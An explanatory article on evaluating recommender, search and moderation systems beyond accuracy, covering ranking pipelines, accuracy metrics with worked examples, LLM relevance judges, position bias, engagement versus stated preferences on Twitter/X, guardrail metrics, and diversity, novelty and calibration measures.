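# Evaluating search, recommendation and moderation systems beyond accuracy

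## How ranking pipelines work and how accuracy is measured

A recommender system selects items for a person, such as videos, songs, products or posts, from a collection too large to look through. A search engine does something similar in response to a query, and a content moderation system removes or holds back items that break a platform's rules. Large platforms often run all three, which together determine what a user sees. Researchers have mostly judged recommender systems by accuracy, meaning how well the selected items match what the user turns out to want. Accuracy has exact definitions and takes little computation, but it leaves out a good deal, such as whether the user needed the recommendation and the long-term effect of a feed on the public that reads it.

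### The stages of a request

When a user opens a short-video app, the first videos have to be ready almost at once, but the app may have something like 100 million to choose from. If a detailed model that uses hundreds of facts about the user and the video needs a tenth of a millisecond per video, scoring all of them would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, while scoring 500 would take 50 milliseconds. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025), which reviewed 228 papers whose methods companies had tried on live users, gives this conflict between quality and delay as the reason platforms split the work into stages.

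Such a sequence of stages is called a pipeline. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes the four usual stages, though Kuaishou's own pipeline has six.

Retrieval comes first and fetches a few thousand candidates from the full catalogue. It mostly relies on a "two-tower" model, in which one neural network turns the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers) and a second network turns each video into a vector. Since the video vectors don't depend on the user, the platform can compute them in advance, then use a fast approximate search to find the ones closest to the user's vector, which become the candidates. Keeping the two networks separate makes this speed possible, but it also means the system can't use facts about a particular pairing of user and video until a later stage.

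Pre-ranking uses another lightweight model to cut the thousands of videos to hundreds. Ranking scores those hundreds with a much larger model, typically by predicting what the user will do with each video, e.g., watch it to the end or press "like". Re-ranking then arranges the final list as a whole, taking variety and business considerations into account. For example, five high-scoring clips from the same creator may each deserve a place but be dull to watch in a row. A video dropped at one stage does not come back at the next, so even a perfect ranking model can only rank the videos that retrieval and pre-ranking kept.

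Moderation acts at several points in the pipeline. A platform may delete a video at upload, so retrieval never finds it. It may drop a candidate between two stages because of the user's age or country, or it may keep the video and lower its score. The social network X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. X has since listed post classification and policy enforcement among the feed's components. An outside observer can't tell whether a post is missing because it scored too low or because a filter removed it.

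A search engine has much the same stages, but its results must be relevant to a query. For someone who types "renew passport", a video about sailing is a wrong answer even if that person loves sailing. A third person can read the query and the page and judge whether they match. A feed has no query, so the system has to infer what the user wants from past behaviour, and only the user can really say whether the inference was right.

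### Precision, recall, AUC and nDCG

The common accuracy metrics all depend on dividing items into relevant and irrelevant ones. In recommendation research, an item usually counts as relevant if the user clicked it, bought it or rated it highly.

Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant items that appear among the first k. Suppose a user has four relevant items in the data, and a system returns a list of five in which the second, third and fifth are relevant. Precision at 5 is 3/5 = 0.6, and recall at 5 is 3/4 = 0.75.

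Reordering the five items changes neither number, although users pay more attention to the top of a list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes the order into account. Each relevant item contributes a gain of 1 (or a higher value if the data include relevance grades), multiplied by a position discount of 1/log2(1 + rank).

| Rank | Relevant | Position discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
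| 1 | no | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | no | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The contributions add up to a discounted cumulative gain of 1.518. The best possible list would have all four relevant items in the first four places and score 1 + 0.631 + 0.500 + 0.431 = 2.562. Dividing 1.518 by 2.562 gives an nDCG of 0.59. If the system had placed its three relevant items at ranks 1, 2 and 3, nDCG would have been 2.131/2.562 = 0.83, but precision and recall would have been the same. The logarithm is a convention that makes second place worth 63% of first place on every platform and screen, regardless of what users actually look at.

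AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The list above contains three relevant and two irrelevant items, which form six such pairs. Only two pairs are in the right order (the relevant items at ranks 2 and 3 are both above the irrelevant one at rank 4), so AUC over these five items is 2/6, or 0.33. A wrong pair at the bottom of a long list lowers AUC as much as a wrong pair at the top, so AUC is better suited to checking a scoring model than to judging a finished page.

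### Offline evaluation, A/B tests and selection bias

In offline evaluation, researchers compute such metrics on stored data, without showing users the system's output. Jannach and Bauer (2020) describe the usual procedure in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*. Researchers start with a table that has users in the rows, items in the columns, and ratings or purchases in some of the cells. They hide some of the filled cells, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden entries. Early work compared predicted and true ratings, e.g., by the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference between them). Later work mostly ranks items and computes recall or nDCG.

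This procedure takes few resources, and anyone with the data can repeat it, but the results are more sensitive to the setup than their decimal places suggest. If researchers hide cells at random, the model may train on what a user did in June and then predict what the same user did in May, which no live system can do. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference, and found that 11 used random splits and 29 did not state how they split the data. The choice of software can also change the results. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) cite evidence that three common evaluation frameworks can give significantly different results for the same algorithm under matching settings. A new model may also win only because nobody tuned the old one properly.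 In *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation*, Bauer, Zangerle and Said (2023) describe a study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues in which simpler, well-tuned methods beat 11 of 12 neural recommenders.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a live system and compares their behavior. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance is, in a sound test, the effect of the change. Companies compare business metrics such as the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions, where an impression is one item shown once to one user), the share of visits that end in a purchase, or the total value of sales. Zou and Sun note that few academics have a platform for running such tests.

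It is unclear how well offline results predict live ones. Jannach and Bauer cite Netflix and several other studies in which offline results poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice. There are counterexamples, including one that Zangerle and Bauer (2022) mention in *Evaluating Recommender Systems*, in which Kamehkhosh and Jannach reproduced their offline results in an online evaluation of the quality that users perceived. A better offline score is some reason to try a system out, but probably not strong evidence that it will work better in practice.

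Part of the problem is selection bias, which arises because feedback exists only for items that an earlier system chose to show. Li and colleagues logged the requests of about 42,000 Kuaishou users over 37 days and kept a sample of the videos that the pipeline had considered and dropped. Of the 82 million videos in the dataset, nearly 89% were never shown to users. Nobody knows whether the users would have liked them, but an offline test normally counts them as irrelevant anyway, so a new system that finds a better video among them is marked down. Training has a similar problem, because the models in the later stages learn from videos that users saw and then have to score candidates that mostly were never shown.

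Researchers can correct for some of this by reweighting recorded reactions, a method called off-policy evaluation. If the old system showed a video in one of every ten comparable requests, each reaction to it counts ten times. This corrects for videos that appeared too rarely, but a video that never appeared has no reactions to reweight. Said and colleagues regard this case, where the user never had a chance to see a relevant item, as the core of the problem.

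### Accurate and useless

Even without these difficulties, a list with a perfect accuracy score may be of little value to the user. Suppose a film service recommends five more Star Wars titles to a user who gave top marks to the first films. She has already seen and liked all five, and her ratings of them are exactly the entries that the researchers hid for the test, so precision, recall and nDCG all equal 1. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, uses Star Wars sequels to make the point that both the prediction error of such a list and its value to the user may be close to zero, since a fan most probably knows the films already. Jannach and Bauer describe a similar problem for shops, in which the system perfectly predicts a purchase that the customer would have made anyway. The recommendation earns the shop little, and it may take the place of another item that the customer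 would have bought only on seeing it.

The list matches what she likes. Whether it helps her depends on what she would have watched without it, which a table of past ratings doesn't record. An A/B test comes closer to measuring this because the second group of users shows what happens without the change.

The argument that accuracy is not enough goes back to a five-page conference paper, *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), by Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan. They argued that the narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even harmed the field, because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. They described their arguments as informal and called for evaluation that begins with the user. In 2005, McNee, Konstan, Lausen and a colleague had already found some experimental support. When they spread recommendation lists over a wider range of topics,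 users were more satisfied with the lists even though average accuracy fell.

Accuracy metrics are still useful. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, points out that they are appropriate when a person wants summaries of the latest matches in a favourite soccer league, because a system that predicts preferences closely serves that person well. The metrics fail when the person wants to explore. Jannach and Bauer list reminding people of things they already know as one purpose of a recommender, and the Star Wars list would suit an evening of rewatching old favourites. The right metric depends on what the system is for, and Jannach and Bauer complain that most published research does not state this.

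### How often evaluations go beyond accuracy

Twenty years after the McNee paper, published evaluations still mostly measure only accuracy. Bauer and colleagues examined 57 papers from 2017 to 2022 about how to evaluate recommenders. Precision appeared in 22 of them, nDCG in 20 and recall in 17. Item coverage, the share of available items that a system ever recommends, appeared under that name in three papers, and a standard measure of variety within a list appeared in one. Going by their list of metrics, about six of the 57 papers used a named metric for something other than accuracy or commercial success, though some custom metrics in the other papers may have done so too.

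More recent surveys had similar findings. In the 50 reproducibility papers from 2020 to 2025, Said and Bellogín found that nDCG and recall were the most common metrics, while diversity and fairness appeared only sporadically. This is a little surprising, because researchers who repeat an older experiment often add metrics to it (one team added 15). *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025), another survey, found a diversity measure in only one work, 1.59% of the total.

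None of these surveys covers the whole field, so there is no single figure for how common the practice is. Papers about evaluation may be more careful than average, in which case the true share would be even lower. Few researchers make up for narrow metrics by asking users. Jannach and Bauer found 117 recommender papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, in 2018 and 2019, and over 92% of them relied on offline experiments alone. At RecSys, the share was almost three in four.

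Jannach and Bauer attribute the focus on accuracy to a "McNamara fallacy", the habit of deciding by whatever is easy to measure, named after the US Secretary of Defense during the Vietnam War. Said and colleagues also blame reviewers, who in their experience object to user studies that contain no improved algorithm. Companies go beyond accuracy by running live tests on sales or watch time, but these measure the platform's goals, which can differ from the user's. Jannach gives the example of a news site that gains clicks from misleading headlines but loses the trust of the readers who clicked.

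### Tool-level and societal metrics

Everything described so far, from recall to click-through rate, concerns the system as a tool. Jannach and Bauer also list society among the parties a recommender affects, if only indirectly, and measuring that effect requires a different kind of metric.

| | Tool-level metric | Societal metric |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The system's output, or users' direct response to it | A state of a population |
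| On whom | Single users or lists, usually averaged | The population as a whole, which may include people who never open the app |
| How long it takes | Hours to weeks | Often months or years |
| Examples | nDCG, click-through rate, views of harmful content | Concentration of attention, political polarisation |

Averaging a metric over users' individual lists does not measure how attention is distributed across items. Suppose 1,000 users each receive a list of five videos, all relevant to that user. If every list holds the same five videos, those five collect all 5,000 impressions. If no two lists overlap, 5,000 videos get one impression each. Precision is 1 at both extremes.

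Some measures don't fit neatly into one column. Customer retention, the share of subscribers who stay, is measured on individual users but changes slowly. It is a main indicator at Netflix, but Jannach reports that changes in retention have been difficult to trace to the recommender, partly because retention is already high and partly because the test needs so many users. By a rough calculation, an A/B test needs about 300,000 users in each group to detect a rise in monthly retention from 98.0% to 98.1% with the customary error rates (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect).

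## Relevance judgments, engagement and user satisfaction

Precision, recall and nDCG all require labels for which items are relevant. For search engines, these labels usually come from people who read and grade documents, and increasingly from language models that do the same. For feeds, they come mostly from what users click, watch and like, and sometimes from surveys. Each source introduces different errors, which affect any score computed from its labels.

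### Human and language-model judges

Many of the human judgments used in search research come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of workshops in which research teams run their systems on the same queries and documents. Each team submits a "run", a ranked list of results for every query. Assessors then read results and grade them, for example from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a full answer. This takes a lot of time, and the assessors have to guess what someone who typed the query would have found helpful.

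A language model can grade relevance much faster than human assessors. It receives the query, a passage and instructions like those given to the assessors, and returns a grade. Researchers test the grades by checking how often the model agrees with people on single passages and whether its grades rank competing systems in the same order as human grades do.

The usual measure of agreement on single passages is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If a person and a model each call half of the passages relevant, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4. *TRUE* (2025), a framework for relevance judgment by language models, reached kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45 against human labels. Agreement was higher when its developers merged the four relevance grades into two.

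Language models often disagree with human judges about individual passages, but they do much better at ordering systems, probably because many of the errors cancel out over a large number of queries. Kendall's tau measures agreement on the ordering as the share of system pairs that two judges order the same way minus the share they order differently. Upadhyay (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared human grades with those of UMBRELA, an open-source language-model judge, on 77 runs from 19 teams at TREC 2024. Tau was 0.89, so the judges disagreed on about one pair in 18. Upadhyay concluded that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for comparing runs. But agreement depends on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites experiments in which human and model labels ranked systems similarly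 by nDCG at 10 but not by precision or recall at 10.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject Upadhyay's conclusion. They point out that weak systems inflate tau because any judge can tell them from good ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, which means that the judges disagreed on the order of about 46 of the 190 pairs. Claims to have beaten the state of the art depend on these comparisons. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries.

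Their other objection is that developers can tune a system to its judge. A system can even rank passages by the judge's grades, as the one Clarke's team entered at TREC 2024 did. It collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and ranked them by grades from the language model GPT-4o. The entry came 5th under automatic assessment and 28th under human assessment.

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would have happened if every team had used UMBRELA to re-rank its results. Re-ranking improved the results according to human grades, so it was a sensible thing to do. But UMBRELA gave twelve of the re-ranked systems an nDCG above 0.95, while human grades put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40, which means UMBRELA and the human judges ordered seven of the ten pairs differently.

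This simulation is an extreme case, because the same labels both ranked the passages and graded the ranking. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. A better judge would leave less room for inflated scores, but nobody would notice an error that the judge and the ranking system share. One precaution is to use models from different families for the two jobs, as *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) does when evaluating generated reports. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends keeping human annotators involved, which seems safer, since models from different companies may well share some errors.

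### Clicks, watch time and position bias

Clicks are easy to collect, and they come from the person doing the search. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims used search logs to infer which results people preferred, partly from how they rephrased failed queries. A search engine trained on these preferences outperformed one with a fixed ranking function.

A missing click is harder to interpret, because the user may have disliked the result or never looked at it. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so results at the top get more clicks than their relevance warrants. This is called position bias. The cleanest way to measure it is to vary the order at random. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* describes an experiment whose control condition showed stories in random order. The researchers also hid how many recommendations each story had received, so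 that earlier readers' choices wouldn't influence later readers.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for position bias by dividing clicks by the probability (the "propensity") that a user looks at that position. It is the same idea as the reweighting in off-policy evaluation, applied to whether the user looked at an item. In this invented example, each link has had 1,000 impressions:

| | Link A, at rank 1 | Link B, at rank 4 |
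|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 120 | 60 |
| Probability that a user looks | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected clicks | 120/0.8 = 150 | 60/0.2 = 300 |
| Clicks per user who looked | 15% | 30% |

Suppose link A appears at rank 1 and link B at rank 4, and B gets half as many clicks. To compare their appeal, the platform only needs to know how many times more often users look at rank 1 than at rank 4. It can estimate this ratio with an experiment that randomly swaps links between the two ranks. If links get four times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 4, users presumably look there four times as often, which would mean that B appeals to twice as large a share of the people who see it as A does.

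The correction depends on accurate propensities. If users actually look at rank 4 with probability 0.4, link B's rate is 15%, the same as A's. The correction also magnifies noise, because every click on B counts five times under the original propensities. With those propensities, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for A and 7.4 for B. At a position where only one user in a hundred looks, a single accidental click would count as a hundred, so practitioners often cap the weights, which reduces noise but adds some bias. The method also assumes that position affects only whether people look. If they click the first result because they trust the search engine, dividing by 0.8 corrects too little.

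Even a perfect correction only recovers what people would click, and they may regret some of those clicks. Said and colleagues complain that many ranking methods still assume a small set of clicks reveals a user's true order of preference. Watch time helps a little, since disappointed viewers can stop watching. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia, reports that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term.

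Video length biases watch time. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute has watched four times as many seconds as someone who finishes a 15-second clip. Counting seconds therefore favours long videos, while counting the percentage watched favours short ones.

### Asking users what they want

Platforms can also use item-level surveys, which ask a random sample of users about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. These surveys include people who rarely click or comment, whereas most engagement often comes from a small fraction of users. Because not everyone answers, platforms give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. This corrects only for differences that the platform has on record, and not, for example, for annoyed users closing the survey.

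Users' survey answers can differ a lot from what a platform infers from their behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asked users of Facebook's short-video feed how well a video matched their interests. Meta had previously used rules of thumb to identify videos that matched, and users confirmed only 48.3% of these matches. A model trained on survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%, and recall from 45.4% to 66.1%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%.

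Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Participants in a workshop summarised by Cunningham and colleagues said it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is a low bar. They also got quite different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large video feed in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers each. Asking users how likely they were to return for more posts like this one raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video matched their interests or was worth their time made no significant difference. This is a good reason to use the question about returning to forecast visits, but it doesn't make that question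 a better measure of satisfaction.

Surveys cover only a tiny share of what people see, so platforms train models to predict the answers users would have given. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Even so, five of the seven platforms there were already using item-level surveys. These platforms may not be typical, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the use of surveys in recommendation was "far from pervasive".

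### Twitter's ranking and users' stated preferences

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feed that maximises engagement also shows people what they say they want. They ran the study on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, with 806 US users recruited through an online platform for paid research participants. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

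Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm to those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

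Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. However, it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want may therefore make their feeds more one-sided. But there may have been few civil posts from the other side to include, since the re-ranking had only about 20 tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

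The study covers one platform at one point in time, and X has changed its algorithm since. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They judged tweets one by one, which is more deliberate than scrolling. The algorithm had also influenced whom people followed and what those accounts posted, so the chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline. If users had already learned to post what the algorithm promotes, the measured differences would understate its effect.

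### Combining predictions into one score

A feed has to put posts in a single order, so a platform needs to combine its predictions about clicks, likes, replies and so on. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of most ranking algorithms as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the platform chooses the weights. They can easily decide which post wins, as in this invented example with a weight of 1 for likes:

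| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Political insult | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.12 |

The insult ranks above the photo once a reply counts more than twice as much as a like. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives 27 as the highest ratio of reply weight to like weight, based on the code that Twitter published in 2023.

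Researchers studied the feeds of 715 US users of X in autumn 2024, using a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. They compared these with the values users reported holding. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

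How well engagement reflects users' values seems to depend on the type of engagement. Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but for replies the correlation was close to zero, and slightly negative among Democrats. People often reply to disagree, and an algorithm that gives replies a large weight may therefore show them more posts they disagree with. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody has yet changed the weights in an experiment to see whether the mismatch goes away.

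Platforms can add other terms to the sum, such as a score for the quality of a post or a predicted survey answer. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta gave a video a fixed bonus if the predicted probability of a favourable answer was above 0.76. They applied a penalty if it was below 0.38, which grew as the probability fell, and changed nothing in between because those predictions were too uncertain. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% (margin of error 0.026) and reports of bad content fell by 1.36%.

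Choosing the weights is difficult. Many platforms want weights that maximise long-term retention, but testing each combination requires a large, long experiment, so they can test only a few. Past data are more plentiful but misleading. People who comment a lot may also return a lot simply because they are enthusiastic, in which case showing them posts that attract comments won't increase retention.

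### Does engagement track value?

The best evidence for engagement is that people return to feeds that use it. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and these users came back less often and spent less time. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. If engagement ranking only tricked people into wasting their time, at least some of them would probably tire of it eventually. Economists also have reason to trust behaviour over surveys, because what people say often fails to predict what they do. Workshop participants also found that bookmarks, long comments and follows, which take real effort, were better signs of long-term retention than quick reactions.

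However, these experiments are less conclusive than they look. They don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the standard feeds also used quality scores and many other terms. They also compare the standard feeds with a chronological feed, which is a weak alternative. Someone may return every day out of habit, or because their friends are there, and still wish the feed were different.

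The case against using engagement as a signal of quality is strongest for the most engaging posts. An internal Facebook analysis found that among posts with very high reach, users rated a larger share than average as "bad for the world" and a smaller share as "good for the world". This can happen even if engagement is a decent signal for most posts. In a collection of 1,000 posts, for example, 990 might have click rates between 2% and 5% that reflect real interest, while the other ten are clickbait with a click rate of 10%. A feed of the ten posts with the highest click rates would then contain only clickbait, even though clickbait makes up just 1% of the collection.

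Creators then make things worse by adapting to the measure. Clarke and Dietz cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies to clicks as much as to language-model judges. In 2019, a Facebook analysis found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages for American identity groups, such as Christians and African Americans. They mainly reposted copied content that had already done well. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

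Short tests can miss the long-term harm that low-quality content does to engagement. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, which had its largest effect on clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. In both cases, judging by the first few weeks would have led the platform to choose the lower-quality feed, even though that feed kept people less active in the long run.

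Much of this evidence comes from leaked documents and workshop participants' accounts of their own companies, so outsiders can't check most of it. The evidence suggests that engagement is a reasonable guide to which ordinary posts people value, but a poor guide for political posts and the most viral ones.

### Guardrail metrics

Because any single target can be misleading, companies also watch guardrail metrics, which a change must not make worse even if it improves the target. A team that wants more sessions per user might use reports of bad content, low survey ratings and the share of views that land on rule-breaking posts as guardrails. A guardrail applies to the whole change and can stop its launch regardless of how many clicks it would bring, whereas a weight in the ranking formula lets a post make up for low quality with enough predicted clicks.

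Guardrail metrics work only if the company decides in advance how much harm it would accept. Suppose a test finds that reports rose by 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4% to +0.8%. The rise is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the change is safe, because the data are compatible with a rise of 0.8%. If the limit is 0.5%, the team needs a larger test before it launches. Some metrics are too insensitive to be very useful as guardrails. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes don't affect users' overall satisfaction with a platform enough for a test to detect it, so finding no change in satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

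Small losses also add up. If each of 50 launches raises reports by 0.1%, too little for most tests to detect, the total rise is about 5%. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks. To measure the accumulated effect, companies keep a holdout, a group of users who don't receive the new features, and compare it with everyone else after six to twelve months.

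## Diversity, novelty and calibration of what a user is shown

Clicks, relevance grades and most survey answers concern one item at a time, so they can't show whether a whole list is monotonous. Researchers therefore also measure properties of the list, such as how varied it is or how well its mix matches the user's past choices. These measures need extra information about the items, usually genres or topics, and the results depend heavily on which information the researcher uses.

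### Variety within a list

Suppose a film service recommends these ten war films to a user. A film is "obvious" if a much simpler system that picks popular films from the user's usual genres would also have recommended it.

| Rank | Genre | Share of users who have seen it | User would like it | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drama | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | Drama | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | Drama | 1/4 | yes | yes |
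| 4 | Comedy | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | Drama | 1/4 | no | yes |
| 6 | Drama | 1/8 | yes | yes |
| 7 | Drama | 1/8 | no | yes |
| 8 | Comedy | 1/16 | yes | no |
| 9 | Thriller | 1/16 | no | no |
| 10 | Documentary | 1/64 | yes | no |

The most common measure of variety is intra-list distance (ILD), the average distance between all pairs of items in the list. Ten films form 45 pairs. If films of the same genre have distance 0 and films of different genres have distance 1, 16 pairs have distance 0 (15 of dramas and one of comedies) and the other 29 have distance 1. ILD is therefore 29/45, or 0.64.

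Category entropy measures how evenly a list is spread across genres. Its formula is −Σ p × log2(p), where p is each genre's share of the list. A list of six dramas, two comedies, one thriller and one documentary has an entropy of 1.57 bits. Entropy would be 0 if all ten films were dramas and 2 bits if each of the four genres made up a quarter of the list. It also depends on how finely the service divides genres. If the service relabelled the six dramas as six different subgenres, such as courtroom drama and family drama, entropy would rise to 3.12 bits, although the user would see the same films.

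Neither measure depends on the order of the list. The first three films are all dramas, so a user who looks no further sees no variety. Moving the documentary up to second place would help this user but would not change either score.

Alpha-nDCG does take order into account. It was designed for ambiguous search queries, where the first page should cover several possible meanings. Suppose the ten films are the results for the query "war", and the person could want any of the four genres. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a survey, gives the usual formula, in which each result has a gain of (1 − α)^r, where r is the number of earlier results with the same meaning. With α at 0.5, the first drama has a gain of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25, but the first comedy has a gain of 1 again. After the same position discounts as in ordinary nDCG, the gains add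 up to 2.70. The best order, which starts with one film of each genre, gives 3.08, so alpha-nDCG is 2.70/3.08 = 0.88. Ordinary nDCG would be 1 in any order, because every film fits some meaning of the query.

Someone has to list the possible meanings before anyone can compute this score. The formula also gives every meaning equal weight, so ranking the only documentary near the bottom lowers the score by the same amount whether half of the searchers want a documentary or one in a thousand does.

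### Novelty and serendipity

Researchers often measure novelty as the average of −log2(popularity), where popularity is the share of users who have seen an item. A film that half of all users have seen contributes 1 bit, and one that a quarter have seen contributes 2. The ten war films total 28 bits, so the list's novelty is 2.8 bits, the same as if about one in seven users had seen each film.

This formula does not account for who receives the list. The documentary that only one user in 64 has seen gets the same score when it is shown to a war-film enthusiast, who may well have seen it. The formula also gives obscure films high scores regardless of their quality, so a list of ten terrible films, each seen by one user in a thousand, would score about 10 bits.

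Serendipity requires an item to be both relevant and unexpected. In the example, the second comedy and the documentary qualify, so serendipity is 2/10 = 0.2. The thriller is unexpected but doesn't count because the user wouldn't like it. The score depends on the simple system used to define what is obvious. A different one might have recommended the documentary, which would then not count.

*Beyond-accuracy* (2023), a review of recommender research, gives a formula for serendipity that scores a relevant item by how much more this user is predicted to like it than the average user. The formula doesn't require a comparison system. However, a fifth sequel can score as highly serendipitous for a Star Wars fan, who likes it far more than most people do but is hardly surprised to see it.

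Selection bias is a particular problem for offline tests of serendipity, because unexpected items are often the ones that the old system rarely showed.

### How features and distances change the result

Researchers can reasonably disagree about which of two lists is more diverse, because ILD depends on how they define distance. Suppose the ten war films are all American, and a second list contains ten dramas from ten countries. If distance is based on genre, the war films have an ILD of 0.64 and the dramas 0. If it is based on country, the war films score 0 and the dramas 1.

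Two researchers can rank the same lists in opposite orders even when they use the same feature. Suppose they place films on a scale from 0 (light-hearted) to 1 (bleak). One list has five films at 0 and five at 1, and the other has ten films spaced evenly along the scale.

| | Average size of the difference in mood | Share of pairs with any difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five films at each end | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
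| Ten evenly spaced films | 0.41 | 1 | 0.11 |

The first two columns are both versions of ILD, with different distance functions. The first favours the list of extremes, although that list contains five films with the same mood at each end and nothing in between. In *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) also often got near-duplicates when they selected items from film and Amazon review data to maximise ILD. They concluded that ILD is unsuitable both for building diverse lists and for judging them.

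The last column is dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items. Ohsaka and Togashi think it is often useful for building varied lists but less useful for measuring how varied a list is. A single pair of duplicates reduces it to 0, however varied the other eight items are.

### Calibration

More variety isn't always better. If 70% of the films a user has watched are dramas and 30% are comedies, adding a thriller and a documentary to the recommended list increases its entropy, but these films may not interest the user. A calibrated list reflects the user's interests in proportion, so a list of ten films would have seven dramas and three comedies.

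In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a paper from Netflix, Steck (2018) explains why a system trained for accuracy tends to drop a user's smaller interest. If a user watches 70% drama and 30% comedy, and the system knows only those shares, always guessing drama is right 70% of the time. Guessing each genre in proportion to its share is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

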